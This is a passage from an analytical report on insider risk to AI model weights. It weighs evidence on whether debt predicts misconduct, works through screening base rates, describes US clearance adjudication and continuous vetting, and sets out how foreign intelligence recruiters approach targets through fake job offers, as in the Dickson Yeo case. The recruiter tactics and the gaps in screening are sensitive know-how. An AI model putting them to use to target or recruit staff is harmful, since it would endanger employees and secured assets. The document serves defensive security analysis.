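Oppler and colleagues favoured the character explanation, that poor self-control leads to both debt and misconduct, but they could not test this because they did not measure self-control. EASI Consult found other studies that linked poor self-control, or similar traits, to debt and to misconduct.

One study found that students who had trouble delaying gratification owed more on their credit cards, and another found a correlation of 0.29 between weak impulse control and compulsive buying. A review of 20 results found a correlation of 0.35 between poor self-control and risky behaviour. Conscientious workers also misbehaved less, with an average correlation of –0.23 across studies. A comparison of imprisoned white-collar criminals with managers who had no such record found large differences on tests of responsibility and respect for social rules.

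If poor self-control were the only thing connecting debt with misconduct, the expected correlation between them would be the product of its correlations with each, 0.29 × 0.35, or about 0.10. Oppler and colleagues observed 0.13, so poor self-control could account for most of their finding. This check is rough, because the two correlations come from different people and cover gambling, smoking and fast driving as well as behaviour at work. Still, it shows that a weak link between debt and misconduct would be expected even if debt itself did no harm.

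In surveys of Americans in bankruptcy counselling, also in EASI Consult's review, more than half blamed the loss of a job, about half blamed illness or medical bills, and about 40% blamed excessive spending or use of credit (people could give several reasons). A credit report that shows only the unpaid bill doesn't show why someone fell into debt, so an employer who treats every debt alike may be penalising people for bad luck. EASI Consult found no study that compared debts from illness with debts from overspending as predictors of misconduct.

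### When the money trouble comes first

Following the same people before and after they lose money is a better way to separate the effect of financial need from that of character. In *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct*, Dimmock, Gerken and van Alfen (2021) matched American financial advisers to their home addresses, estimated how much value each home had gained or lost, and tracked the advisers' misconduct over time. Advisers whose homes did worse in value committed more misconduct.

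Dimmock and colleagues compared each adviser's misconduct before and after their home lost value, so a lasting trait such as low self-control cannot explain why misconduct rose afterwards. They also compared each adviser with others who worked at the same firm and lived in the same postcode area, because a lax manager or a bad year for the town should have affected them all.

When house prices fall, local customers lose money too, and they may complain about advice they would otherwise have accepted. Complaints could then increase without any adviser behaving worse. Dimmock and colleagues therefore looked at misconduct against customers in other states, whose homes were in different markets, and found that the adviser's housing losses still predicted misconduct.

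A working version of *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* attributes part of the increase in misconduct to wilful acts such as churning, which means trading heavily in a client's account to earn commissions. Churning is hard to do through distraction alone, so this finding suggests that some advisers were deliberately raising money, not just making careless mistakes because they were worried about their houses.

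Two further results are consistent with financial need being a cause. The effect was stronger among advisers who had more difficulty borrowing, and who therefore had fewer honest ways to cover a loss. It was also stronger among those whose careers would suffer less from misconduct. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the threat of losing a good job restrains people even when they are short of money. Many AI researchers have a great deal to lose in this way, but a contractor on a six-month placement at a data centre may not.

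No foreign service was recruiting these advisers, so targeting cannot explain the result either. The result is the best available evidence that losing money can itself make some people more likely to break the rules. Character may still play a part, because reckless people may respond to a loss more recklessly, but it cannot fully explain the result.

McLean, Wang and Zhao found that advisers in places where investors were most optimistic about local stocks were 23% more likely to face a misconduct case the following year. High optimism tends to come before poor returns, so some of the recorded cases may have more to do with customers' disappointment than with anything dishonest the adviser did. This is a reason to be careful with any study of adviser misconduct. The housing study is less exposed to the problem because it compares advisers in the same postcode area and checks out-of-state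 customers separately, but a customer's complaint is still an imperfect measure of what an adviser did.

Newer work has found influences on advisers' conduct that are unrelated to their current finances. NC State's *Where Financial Advisors Grew Up Influences Their Business Ethics* describes a study by Clifford, Ellis and Gerken (Gerken also worked on the housing paper). Advisers who grew up in areas with more misbehaviour were more likely to commit misconduct as adults. Ellis stressed that this does not mean any particular person from such an area will act unethically. Few people would want employers to screen applicants by childhood address, however well it predicted misconduct, and some of the same objections apply to screening by debt.

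Applying findings about advisers to staff with access to model weights requires a large extrapolation. An adviser can profit from misconduct within days by using existing clients and accounts, and usually risks a fine or dismissal, whereas an engineer who copies weights has to find a buyer and risks prison. Financial pressure alone may therefore lead fewer engineers to act. A recruiter with an offer removes the need to find a buyer, and can make the risk of prison seem smaller by presenting the work as consulting.

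A housing loss also differs from financial distress as Thompson defined it. Advisers who lost money on their homes might still have paid every bill on time, and a credit check would then have found nothing wrong. The study is stronger evidence that financial pressure matters than that any particular method can detect it.

### Feeling poor and being in debt

Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, argue in *Identifying and Validating Observable Measures of Psychological Financial Strain (not Debt)* that employers should pay less attention to debt and more to how people feel about their finances. Some insiders turned to crime over debts of about $1,000, while many people with large debts never did. How financially pressed a person feels, whatever they owe, might explain the difference.

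That argument is plausible but weaker than it looks, because any imperfect predictor has exceptions in both directions. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer even though some heavy smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do. The exceptions would count against debt as a predictor only if they were so common that the two groups hardly differed, and Thompson's figures suggest that they do differ. The exceptions also don't show that strain would predict misconduct better than debt. To test that, a study would have to measure both in the same people and compare how well each predicted misconduct.

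Some indirect evidence supports the idea. EASI Consult cites research in which people under more financial stress were less committed to their employer and more often absent from work. After Aldrich Ames was arrested, the CIA surveyed 1,790 randomly chosen employees about the vulnerabilities that lead to espionage. Wilder reports that they ranked thwarted ambition, anger, loneliness and a sense of going unrecognised first, problem behaviour such as drug abuse second, and crises and stresses over debt, work or depression third. The survey measured opinion in an agency that Ames had just badly damaged, so it is better evidence of what staff believed than of what causes espionage.

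The MITRE team began with more than 700 research papers and consulted 27 people who work in vetting or insider-threat programmes. MITRE's *Defining and Measuring Psychological Financial Strain (not Debt)* (2024) explains how they narrowed a long list of characteristics to eight that seemed both relevant and practical to measure:

- difficulty meeting needs and obligations, as the person perceives it
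- how often the person feels unable to meet needs
- worry and stress about money
- an expectation of being unable to meet future needs
- self-esteem that depends on money
- giving money a high priority
- unwillingness to change one's lifestyle to improve matters
- unwillingness to restructure debt

The list covers both need and greed. The first four items describe someone who feels short of money, the fifth fits Ames's own account of why he spied, and the sixth could describe a well-paid person who wants more. An overall score could therefore be high for quite different reasons, and the employer would need to know which applied before deciding whether to offer help.

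To test the measures, MITRE recruited 323 employees of a medium-sized organisation in Washington, DC, where staff commonly go through vetting. Each employee answered 92 questions about themselves and chose a family member, a close friend and a manager to answer the same questions about them. The employees also let MITRE see their web browsing on the organisation's systems. MITRE wanted to find out whether an employer could assess a person's financial strain without asking that person.

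The 92 questions could be cut to 29. Family members judged three of the eight characteristics successfully, managers judged one, and close friends none. Combining the answers of family members and managers raised the total to five. Visits to finance-related websites had no statistically significant relation to financial strain. In a sample of 323, a correlation of about 0.16 or more would probably have shown up, so any real link is likely to be weak, at least among people who know that someone is looking at their browsing. MITRE concluded that there was no evidence to justify monitoring browsing for signs of financial strain, which is useful for any AI company considering such monitoring.

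The study validated a way of measuring financial strain, using the employee's own questionnaire as the standard in every comparison. MITRE writes that five measures "showed promise for detecting insider risk", but the evidence is that relatives and managers can partly tell how an employee feels about money. The study cannot show whether employees who feel that way are more likely to betray their employer, because it did not record whether anybody had misused access. Compromise is also too rare for a sample of 323 to answer that question.

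MITRE also proposed a ranking of risk, with people who have both debt and strain at the top, followed by those with strain alone, those with debt alone, and those with neither. Ranking strain alone above debt alone would shift attention away from people who owe a lot but are coping. The ranking is a hypothesis, and MITRE recommends piloting and validating the measures in working insider-risk programmes.

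Even if the ranking is right, the method could be harder to accept than a credit check. It works best when an employer interviews someone's family about their worries, which many employees would find more intrusive. The family's answers had no consequences in the study, and they would change once people knew that their relative's job depended on them.

### Applying the rates to 500 people

Suppose an AI company has 500 people with weight access, and one in 1,000 such people would deliberately misuse that access over five years. The company checks everyone for the kinds of problem that Thompson counted and flags anyone who has them. If Thompson's rates apply, the check flags 47.5% of the people who would misuse access and 10% of those who wouldn't.

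Among 500 people, at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected number compromised is 0.5, so a company of this kind would more likely than not have no case at all. The check flags 47.5% of compromised people and 10% of honest people, which gives expected counts of 0.24 and about 50. The chance that any one flagged person is compromised is therefore 0.24 divided by 50.2, or roughly 1 in 210, and nearly everyone flagged would be wrongly suspected.

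The remaining 0.26 expected compromises, slightly more than half of the total, fall among the 450 people without a flag. Each of them is much less likely to be compromised, at about 1 in 1,700, but there are nine times as many of them, so a company that watched only the flagged staff would be watching the wrong people more often than not. EASI Consult similarly says of vetting in general that the absence of bad financial behaviour is no evidence of good judgement or reliability.

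The base rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it.

| Assumed base rate | Expected compromises among 500 | People flagged | Chance that a flagged person is compromised | Chance for an unflagged person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 52 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 170 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 17,000 |
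| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | 50 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 170,000 |

The number of people flagged hardly changes with the base rate, because nearly all of them are honest. The check misses 52.5% of compromises at every base rate. The base rate does affect how likely a flagged person is to misuse access. But even if one person in 100 were going to misuse it, which would be an extraordinarily high rate, 21 of every 22 flagged people would be innocent.

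Wilder describes the same difficulty in government. Many people show the common warning signs, but very few of them ever spy. The FBI arrested 12 people for espionage in 1984, and authorities arrested eight intelligence insiders in 1985, which the press called the "Year of the Spy". In 2015, more than 1.2 million people held top secret clearances, and there were far fewer arrests. She argues that there are too few cases for a meaningful statistical prediction of who will become a spy.

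Thompson's rates probably make the check look more useful than it is. With the rates from Oppler and colleagues, 28.4% and 16.1%, the company would flag about 80 people instead of 50. The chance that a flagged person was compromised would fall to about 1 in 570, and the check would miss 72% of the expected compromises. A recession would also make the check less useful. If it raised the share of honest staff with financial problems from 10% to 20%, and Thompson's other rate stayed the same, the company would flag 100 people, each with a 1 in 420 chance of being compromised.

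Most of the inputs are guesses to some degree. The 500 is an illustration, and any company can use its own count instead. The base rate is a guess without firm evidence. The 1985 figure for government staff covers a single year and only known spies, and staff with weight access may face more determined recruiters, so the true figure could be much higher, though nobody knows by how much.

The 47.5% and 10% rates were each measured in a group of 40 people. Allowing for chance, the share of honest colleagues with financial problems could be from about 4% to 23%, which would mean between 20 and 115 false flags among 500 people. Applying these rates to AI staff is a further guess, because their finances often differ from those of government employees.

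A flag would still carry some information, and the theft of a frontier model could do so much harm that even a small reduction in risk might be worth having. If the company took weight access away from all 50 flagged people, the expected number of compromises would fall from 0.5 to about 0.26. It would have to remove nearly 240 people at random to get the same reduction. The check is therefore almost five times as effective as chance per person removed if Thompson's rates are right, and less than twice as effective with those of Oppler and colleagues. But a company that reviewed its access list and removed 240 people who did not need to be on it would gain as much without looking into anyone's debts.

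## What security-clearance decisions and continuous checks show

The US government examines the finances of millions of people before giving them access to secrets. It refuses some of them because of debt and monitors those it approves for new problems. Its rules show how an employer can judge a debt by its circumstances, and its records show how often it refuses people for financial reasons. It is much harder to tell whether the refusals prevent any spying.

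### How an adjudicator weighs a debt

Since June 2017, the officials who decide on clearances, known as adjudicators, have all used ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as SEAD 4. Its 13 guidelines cover matters such as foreign contacts, drug use and criminal conduct. Guideline F covers finances.

ODNI gives several reasons for worrying about debt. Failure to pay may indicate poor self-control or an unwillingness to follow rules, which is the character explanation discussed earlier. A person who owes too much may turn to crime to raise money, which is the need explanation. Debt may also be a symptom of another problem, such as gambling or heavy drinking. Guideline F doesn't mention recruiters who look for debtors, but adjudicators must consider the potential for pressure or exploitation in every case.

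The adjudicator begins by checking whether the person's history fits any of nine disqualifying conditions:

- inability to pay debts
- unwillingness to pay them, whatever the person can afford
- a history of not meeting financial obligations
- deceptive or illegal practices, such as embezzlement or expense fraud
- consistent overspending, or frivolous or irresponsible spending
- failure to file or pay income tax, or a fraudulent return
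- affluence that known legal income cannot explain
- borrowing to gamble or to pay gambling debts
- hiding gambling losses or other problems caused by gambling

None of these has a dollar threshold, so a small debt that somebody refuses to pay may raise concern when a large mortgage does not.

The adjudicator then looks for mitigating conditions, meaning facts that reduce the weight of a concern. Guideline F lists seven:

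- The problem is old, rare or unlikely to recur, and casts no doubt on the person's present reliability.
- The cause was largely beyond the person's control, such as job loss, illness, divorce or identity theft, and the person acted responsibly.
- The person has had counselling from a legitimate source, and there are clear signs that the problem is under control.
- The person has started to repay in good faith and is keeping to the plan.
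- The person has reasonable grounds to dispute the debt, and documents to support them.
- The unexplained money came from a legal source.
- The person has made an arrangement with the tax authority and is keeping to it.

Most of these mitigating conditions require more than a good reason for the debt. For example, someone who loses a job and then ignores letters from creditors doesn't fully meet the condition about events beyond their control, because it also requires them to have acted responsibly.

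The adjudicator finally judges the whole person, considering nine factors that include how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, what motivated it and whether it is likely to recur. ODNI assigns no weights to these factors. A single concern can be enough for a refusal, and any doubt counts against the applicant. An adjudicator can therefore refuse an applicant without concluding that they are likely to spy.

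An adjudicator can also approve a clearance with a warning or with conditions. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, Jones's July 2026 compilation of official figures, notes that conditional approval is available for only five of the 13 guidelines, including the one on finances.

### One applicant's case

Contractors who face refusal of a clearance can take their case to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which publishes its decisions without the applicants' names. The procedure comes from the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), a directive that now incorporates the 2017 guidelines. The DOHA Appeal Board's *ISCR Case No. 25-00082* (2026) is an example of the procedure in practice.

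On 4 April 2025 the department sent the applicant a statement of reasons, which set out the government's concerns. It contained three allegations, all under Guideline F: that she had not filed her federal and state tax returns on time for 2021, 2022 and 2023; that she had about $20,000 in overdue consumer debts; and that in 2019 she had cleared about $60,000 of debt through Chapter 7 bankruptcy, a court procedure that cancels most of what a person owes.

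The Appeal Board's decision does not list which disqualifying conditions applied, but the facts make them easy to identify. The late tax returns fit the condition on income tax. The consumer debts fit inability or unwillingness to pay, and together with the bankruptcy they amount to a history of not meeting obligations.

The applicant blamed hardships beyond her control and said she had tried in good faith to resolve her debts, arguments that both correspond to mitigating conditions. The administrative judge found that she had not shown financial responsibility and that her problems were continuing and not under control. He concluded that she had not fully established any mitigating condition and refused the clearance on 29 December 2025.

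She appealed without a lawyer. The losing side has 15 days to give notice of an appeal, according to Mondaq's *DoD Employees, Contractors Can Appeal Security Clearance Decisions*. Three judges then review the existing record and accept no new evidence, as *DOHA Hearings* explains. They decide only whether the first judge's decision was arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. She asked them to give her hardships more weight but did not identify an error, so they upheld the refusal on 18 March 2026, almost a year after the statement of reasons.

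The case was only about whether she managed her money responsibly, and none of the allegations involved a recruiter, a mishandled document or a lie. An AI company that relied on credit reports would probably have found the overdue debts but not the late tax returns, which credit reports do not cover.

Civil servants and members of the armed forces follow a different route. Until February 2026, some of them had their hearings at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also conducts the investigations. The Department of War's *Legal Determination* (2026) ended this because an executive order requires someone other than the investigating body to hear the case. The department's general counsel also found that DCSA had not met requirements on lawyers, witnesses and the timely sharing of evidence. He voided decisions that relied on those hearings and sent the cases to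 the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA).

### How often money is the reason

Refusals of any kind are rare. DOHA's director said that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to minutes from NISPPAC (2026), an advisory committee of officials and contractors. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025) reports about 722,800 completed adjudications in fiscal year 2025 but does not give the number of refusals. The most recent official count in Jones's compilation is for 2021, when DCSA recorded 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases, or 0.22%.

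A rate of 0.22% is about a ninth of the 2% that the director's figure implies. The 2021 total also included checks for ordinary government jobs and identity cards, so it is a poor measure of how clearance applicants fare. The underlying data are also unreliable. Government auditors checked 305 clearance statistics for one quarter of 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. One agency had reported 839 top secret adjudications for contractors, but its case records showed 142.

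The evidence on reasons for refusal is better. The table combines counts that EASI Consult and Jones took from official sources with counts from *Data Analysis of Security Clearance Appeal Decisions* (Miller, 2018), a draft Carnegie Mellon University study.

| Group | Size | Financial issues | Most common issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened in 2008, sample A | 4,247 people | 846 issues | Foreign influence (2,039) |
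| Investigations opened in 2008, sample B | 1,437 people | 420 issues | Not finances, which ranked fourth |
| DOHA decisions, 1996–2016 | 20,514 cases | 10,720 cases (52%) | Finances |
| Contractors refused clearance in 2017 | 486 cases | 378 cases (78%) | Finances |
| Contractors' clearances suspended in fiscal 2017 | 114 cases | 6 citations | Criminal conduct (39) |

Financial issues also ranked first in more recent counts of DOHA decisions, outnumbering all other issues combined in both 2024 and 2025. ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons Security Clearances Were Denied and Revoked in 2024* (2025) covered 624 cases, and Hakamaa, a former background investigator, counted 627 for 2025 on the same site. The totals are somewhat uncertain, because Hakamaa describes 627 as a drop of a quarter from the year before, which doesn't match the 624 cases reported for 2024.

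In the published counts, finances are the leading cause of clearance refusals among defence contractors. In the Department of Energy's hearings, however, alcohol is the most common concern, and among contractors whose clearances the government suspended in 2017, criminal conduct was cited far more often than money. Those contractors already had access, so they are more like an AI company's existing staff than applicants are. The comparison between suspensions and refusals is rough, because they cover different periods and the refusals include only people who had earlier received an interim decision.

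The 2008 figures count issues rather than people, and one person can have several, so 846 financial issues among 4,247 people doesn't mean that a fifth of them had money trouble. Sample A drew on electronic databases but left out what people admitted in polygraph interviews, while sample B included those admissions but left out the databases. Sample B had more financial issues per person (0.29 against 0.20). Questioning people may reveal problems that databases miss, though the two samples may also have contained different kinds of people.

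Investigators rated the financial issues of 113 people as important, and at most 12 of them also had an important issue under another guideline. If poor self-control were usually behind serious debt, we would expect more of them to have had trouble with alcohol, drugs or the police. The small overlap is mild evidence against the character explanation, although people with several such problems may seldom apply for a high-level clearance.

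### What 20,514 decisions show

Miller's collection includes both first decisions by DOHA judges and rulings by the Appeal Board. Just over two-thirds of the applicants lost their cases. The success rate was about four percentage points higher for applicants with financial concerns than for the others, a correlation of 0.045 between having a financial concern and obtaining a clearance. For personal conduct, the guideline that covers dishonesty, the correlation was –0.31.

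An undated tally in ClearanceJobsBlog's *Almost Half of All Appeals at DOHA Involve Financial Issues* looks worse for debtors. DOHA upheld almost 82% of the refusals in which finances were the only issue, mostly because the applicants had not dealt with the debts that led to the refusal. This need not contradict Miller, since the years and types of case may differ.

Lying hurt applicants' chances of getting a clearance far more than debt did. Miller examined false statements in a sample of 5,043 cases. In 56% of them, the applicant had deliberately given false information on the application or to an investigator. The regression results imply that about 5% of these applicants obtained a clearance, compared with 41% of those not accused of lying and 58% of those who successfully rebutted an accusation. The sample was not representative, but the gap is too large to dismiss. An applicant in debt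 therefore has good reason to admit it, even though the woman in case 25-00082 lost her case without being accused of dishonesty.

Miller also found at least 420 people with a record of earlier misconduct at work, including misuse of an employer's systems, fraud and theft. Financial concerns were slightly less common in cases involving security violations, mishandled information or misuse of computers, with correlations between –0.045 and –0.062. Taken at face value, these correlations would suggest that people in debt are safer than others.

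A more likely explanation is the way cases enter the collection. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 employees have serious debts, 100 have mishandled files, and ten have both problems, the number expected by chance. If DOHA sees only the 1,090 people with at least one of these problems, 1% of the debtors it sees will have mishandled files, compared with 100% of the 90 people without serious debts. Debt would then look protective even though it made no difference. This selection could also hide a real link between debt and misconduct, so Miller's negative correlations are weak evidence about the wider workforce.

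### What continuous vetting added

Under the old system, an adjudicator rechecked a cleared person's finances only when the next review was due. Continuous vetting instead uses automated checks of credit reports, criminal files and other records. DCSA counted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025.

The periodic reviews are now disappearing. In May 2026, DCSA dropped them for contractors enrolled in continuous vetting, according to *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026). These contractors now update a questionnaire every five years instead, whatever their clearance level. The Department of Energy reinvestigates people only when continuous vetting flags something, according to NISPPAC.

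Some of the record checks are still incomplete. DCSA is enrolling contractors in stages in Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new entries in a person's criminal record. The agency is starting with people whose fingerprints have been on file since May 2018, followed by those on file since June 2010, and then everyone else.

Automated checks would find money trouble about two years earlier, on average, than reviews held every five years. If the trouble can begin at any time, the average wait for the next review is two and a half years. An automated check can find it once a lender reports it, perhaps a few months after the first missed payment. The gain would be larger where reviews were further apart. This is an estimate based on the time between reviews, and DCSA's fact sheet does not report how early its alerts arrive or how many of them concern money.

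Only six of the citations in the 2017 suspensions were financial, which suggests that money trouble seldom leads to an immediate loss of access. But those suspensions happened before most of the workforce was under continuous vetting, and many financial alerts may end in a repayment plan rather than a suspension.

When an alert raises a concern about someone who already has a clearance, ODNI tells the adjudicator to consider whether the person reported the problem voluntarily, answered questions truthfully, sought help, and has resolved it or is likely to. The adjudicator must also consider suspending the clearance while the case is open. If the government proposes revoking the clearance, the person receives a statement of reasons and can contest it. The Department of War points out that the head of an agency can still suspend access at any time.

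Debt usually builds up slowly, as it did for most of the indebted spies in the case files, so earlier alerts could leave time to offer help. Continuous checks are much less suited to finding greed or secret income, because a credit report lists only what people owe.

### Why refusals don't show that debt predicts spying

Finances could be the most common reason for refusal even if people in debt were no more likely to spy than anyone else, because debt is common and leaves records, and Guideline F instructs adjudicators to count it. A common trait with no link to spying would also become a leading reason for refusal if the guideline listed it.

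The government also cannot learn whether the people it refuses would have become spies, because they never get access to the secrets. If 1,000 applicants lose their clearance cases over debt and none of them ever spies, the records would look the same whether the refusals prevented several betrayals or none.

Researchers could partly test whether debt makes people less reliable by comparing the later conduct of people who received a clearance despite their debts with that of colleagues who had none. But adjudicators cleared the people with debts because those debts seemed to have an acceptable explanation. If they turned out to be as reliable as their colleagues, it might mean that debt does not matter much, or that adjudicators are good at recognising the debts that do.

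Comparing judges could help to separate these possibilities. If judges receive cases more or less by chance and some approve more debtors than others, the extra people the lenient judges approve are those the strict judges would have refused. Their later conduct is the closest available substitute for observing refused applicants. Miller proposed comparing judges in future work, but to look for bias in their decisions rather than to track later conduct. A study of later conduct would need to count security violations, since espionage is too rare.

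To study espionage itself, researchers would need to follow around four million people, and continuous vetting now covers that many. DCSA could check whether financial alerts had been more common among people later caught spying than among everyone else. It would have to account for the effects of its own response, because if an alert leads to counselling or a suspension, a person who might have spied may never do so, and the alert will look like a false alarm.

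### Whether the mitigating conditions reduce risk

EASI Consult found no study of whether the mitigating conditions reduce later security violations. All the research it reviewed dealt with other outcomes, such as whether people got into financial trouble again. Treating these findings as evidence about security assumes that people who stop missing payments also become less likely to betray an employer.

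EASI Consult's "recidivism rate" of 19% to 34% for bankruptcy counselling is the figure most likely to mislead. The 19% is the share of 4,310 people in bankruptcy counselling in one study who had previously had credit counselling. The 34% is the share of people in a bankruptcy study who had filed for bankruptcy before. Neither study followed people after counselling, so neither shows how many got into financial trouble again.

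A more useful study in the review compared people who had sought credit counselling with others who had similar credit records and had not. Three years later, the counselled group generally had better credit records, and the improvement was largest among those who had started with the worst scores. The counselling itself may not have caused the improvement, because people who seek it may be more determined to change. This matters less to an adjudicator than to a counsellor, since seeking counselling is a good sign even if the counselling has no effect.

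The evidence on repayment is thinner. Among people in bankruptcy counselling, 95% said they were willing to cut their spending and 64% said they would change their lifestyle, but these are only intentions. EASI Consult found no research on disputed debts or on people who had kept to a repayment plan.

Evidence on whether older debts matter less is mixed. EASI Consult cites a finding that younger workers were absent more often, which slightly supports the idea that people become more responsible with age. But older students owed more on their credit cards than younger ones, probably because they had more time to run up balances. EASI Consult concluded that the passage of time should excuse an old problem only if the person's present finances also look sound.

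Guideline F treats debt as a concern both because it can be a sign of character and because people in debt need money. Excusing debts caused by illness or job loss fits the first reason better than the second. EASI Consult points out that people whose problems come from outside events may still need extra income. The requirement that the person acted responsibly partly addresses this, since a manageable repayment plan also relieves the financial pressure.

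Gambling looks harder to overcome. EASI Consult reports a 92% relapse rate within a year for Gamblers Anonymous, a self-help group, based on research in which only 8% of members abstained for a year or more. This rate counts anyone who gambled at all as having relapsed, even if they gambled much less than before. In another study in the same review, only 14.5% of slot-machine gamblers relapsed in the year after behavioural treatment. The two figures come from different groups and treatments, and are too far apart for an adjudicator to rely on either.

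The 92% and the 19% to 34% for bankruptcy counselling measure different things, so they should not be compared, although EASI Consult presents them together. Gambling still deserves serious attention. In the studies EASI Consult reviewed, as many as 60% of pathological gamblers had committed illegal acts to pay for their gambling, and the most common reason they gave for relapsing was a need for money. Someone who has stopped gambling but still has large debts may therefore be at risk of starting again.

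### Whether adjudicators agree with one another

Because the nine whole-person factors have no fixed weights, two careful adjudicators could reach different decisions about the same debt. A direct test of how often this happens would be to give the same files to several adjudicators who could not see one another's decisions. The official figures provide only indirect evidence.

DOHA's lawyers review statements of reasons before the government sends them to contractors. According to NISPPAC, they reviewed 1,024 in the year before March 2026 and rejected 90, about 9%, as factually or legally inaccurate. The reviews protect people from facing mistaken allegations, but the rejections show that the investigators and adjudicators who prepare cases make errors fairly often. Even when a statement is accurate, one judge can approve a clearance that another would refuse.

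Refusal rates have also varied widely between agencies. In fiscal 2015, the last year for which the government named the agencies, the CIA refused 8.5% of initial cases, the Defense Intelligence Agency 0.0% and the FBI 0.1%. Jones reports the official explanation that agencies follow different procedures. The FBI, for example, may drop an applicant during an earlier suitability check and does not count this as a clearance refusal. The gap in rates therefore cannot be used to measure how much adjudicators disagree.

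The Appeal Board asks only whether a decision was reasonable and lawful, so it could uphold a refusal and an approval in two nearly identical cases. A high rate of upheld refusals therefore doesn't mean that judges agree. In May 2025 ODNI was planning a comprehensive review of SEAD 4, according to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025). A trial that gave the same files to different judges would show the reviewers how much of a decision about debt depends on the applicant and how much on the judge.

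## How recruiters use job sites and professional networks

An adjudicator can look up the debts of an employee with a clearance, but recruiters for foreign intelligence services usually start with less private facts, such as where a person works, what they work on and whether they want a new job, because people publish these themselves. In 1958 a Soviet agent had to approach Nelson Drummond as he walked home from work, whereas a recruiter in another country can now search by job title and write to everyone who looks promising.

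### The usual sequence

On 3 June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint bulletin about fake recruiters. In the Canadian edition, *Safeguarding our secrets*, the agencies blame China's military intelligence services and describe how an approach usually unfolds. The table combines their description with details from court records.

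| Stage | What the recruiter does | What the target may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Posts adverts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, or searches profiles, and ranks people by their likely access | A vague analyst or consultant job at a firm with little history |
| Interview | Talks by video or message, and asks about duties and contacts | Curiosity about whom the target knows |
| Trial report | Pays for a short paper on a harmless topic | Quick payment, sometimes from a stranger's account |
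| Personal questions | Asks about work, money and family | Questions that have nothing to do with the report |
| Further requests | Offers more for "non-public" material and moves to an encrypted app | A client whose name never comes up |

The personal questions come from court records, not the bulletin, and a recruiter may ask them at any stage. According to the bulletin, recruiters pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, and may send the money through a service such as PayPal or Wise, or in cryptocurrency. Each request is only slightly more serious than the one before, so there may be no clear moment when the job turns into spying.

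*Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes how two supposed recruiters approached reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). One, who called himself William Harrison and claimed to work for a consultancy in Singapore, offered $300 an article plus "unlimited bonuses". When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong phone number and a different, Chinese name. The other recruiter sent a link that looked like ones Chinese state-backed hackers had used to steal files. An offer of consulting work can therefore be an attempt to break into the target's accounts, in which case it doesn't matter whether the target is in debt.

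The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's April 2025 notice, *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees*, lists more warning signs, including unusually high pay for remote work, flattery, pressure to move off the platform, talk of an exclusive opportunity, and hiring and payment within weeks. These signs are probably more useful to civil servants than to AI engineers, who can expect legitimate offers of high pay and quick hiring. Later signs are more useful to an engineer, especially a request for information that their employer hasn't published.

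The center also advises government staff to declare all outside work, including gig work, and to have a security officer review any offer. Such a rule might have exposed James Fondren's paid opinion papers. It recommends that employers provide training, clear rules about which information is sensitive, and easy access to financial, career and mental-health support for both current and departing staff. It does not advise employers to check how much their staff owe.

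### Dickson Yeo's consultancy

The Justice Department's *Statement of Offense* against Jun Wei Yeo, also known as Dickson Yeo, is one of the fullest accounts from the recruiter's side. In 2020, Yeo agreed that it was accurate and pleaded guilty to acting in the United States as an illegal agent of a foreign power.

Yeo was a Singaporean doctoral student in public policy. After he gave a presentation in Beijing in 2015, people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. One asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese army. He refused, but kept working for them. He later recruited Americans in much the same way they had recruited him.

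His handlers wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt", first about Southeast Asia and later about the United States. At a meeting in a hotel room, one of them asked for material on the US Department of Commerce, artificial intelligence and the trade war.

In 2018 a handler told Yeo to set up a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. Yeo gave it the same name as a prominent American consultancy and received more than 400 résumés. He told investigators that 90% came from US military and government personnel with security clearances. The Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison* repeats his figure as fact.

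He passed the interesting résumés to a handler. Max Lesser, an analyst who studies these schemes, told Cybersecurity Dive that a résumé can reveal how an organisation works, so these had some value even if nobody replied to the applicants. An AI engineer's résumé might show who maintains the storage for model weights.

Yeo also searched a professional networking site for people whose job descriptions suggested useful access. Once he had contacted a few, the site began to suggest others. He checked the suggestions almost every day, called the algorithm relentless, and said it felt almost like an addiction. Such sites presumably suggest people who resemble a user's existing contacts, so one well-placed contact can lead a recruiter to that person's colleagues.

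The handlers advised Yeo to find out next whether a target was dissatisfied at work, had financial troubles, had children to support and got on well with him. The statement describes three people he recruited.

The first was a civilian with a high-level clearance who worked with the US Air Force on the F-35B fighter. Yeo found him on the networking site in about 2015. The man confided that he had money problems. He wrote a report and told Yeo what Japan's purchase of F-35s would mean for the region.

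The second was an Army officer at the Pentagon who had answered the fake job advert. He told Yeo his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him, but the statement mentions no money trouble. Yeo told him the clients were in Korea and other Asian countries. The officer wrote about how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and Yeo paid at least $2,000 into the bank account of the officer's wife.

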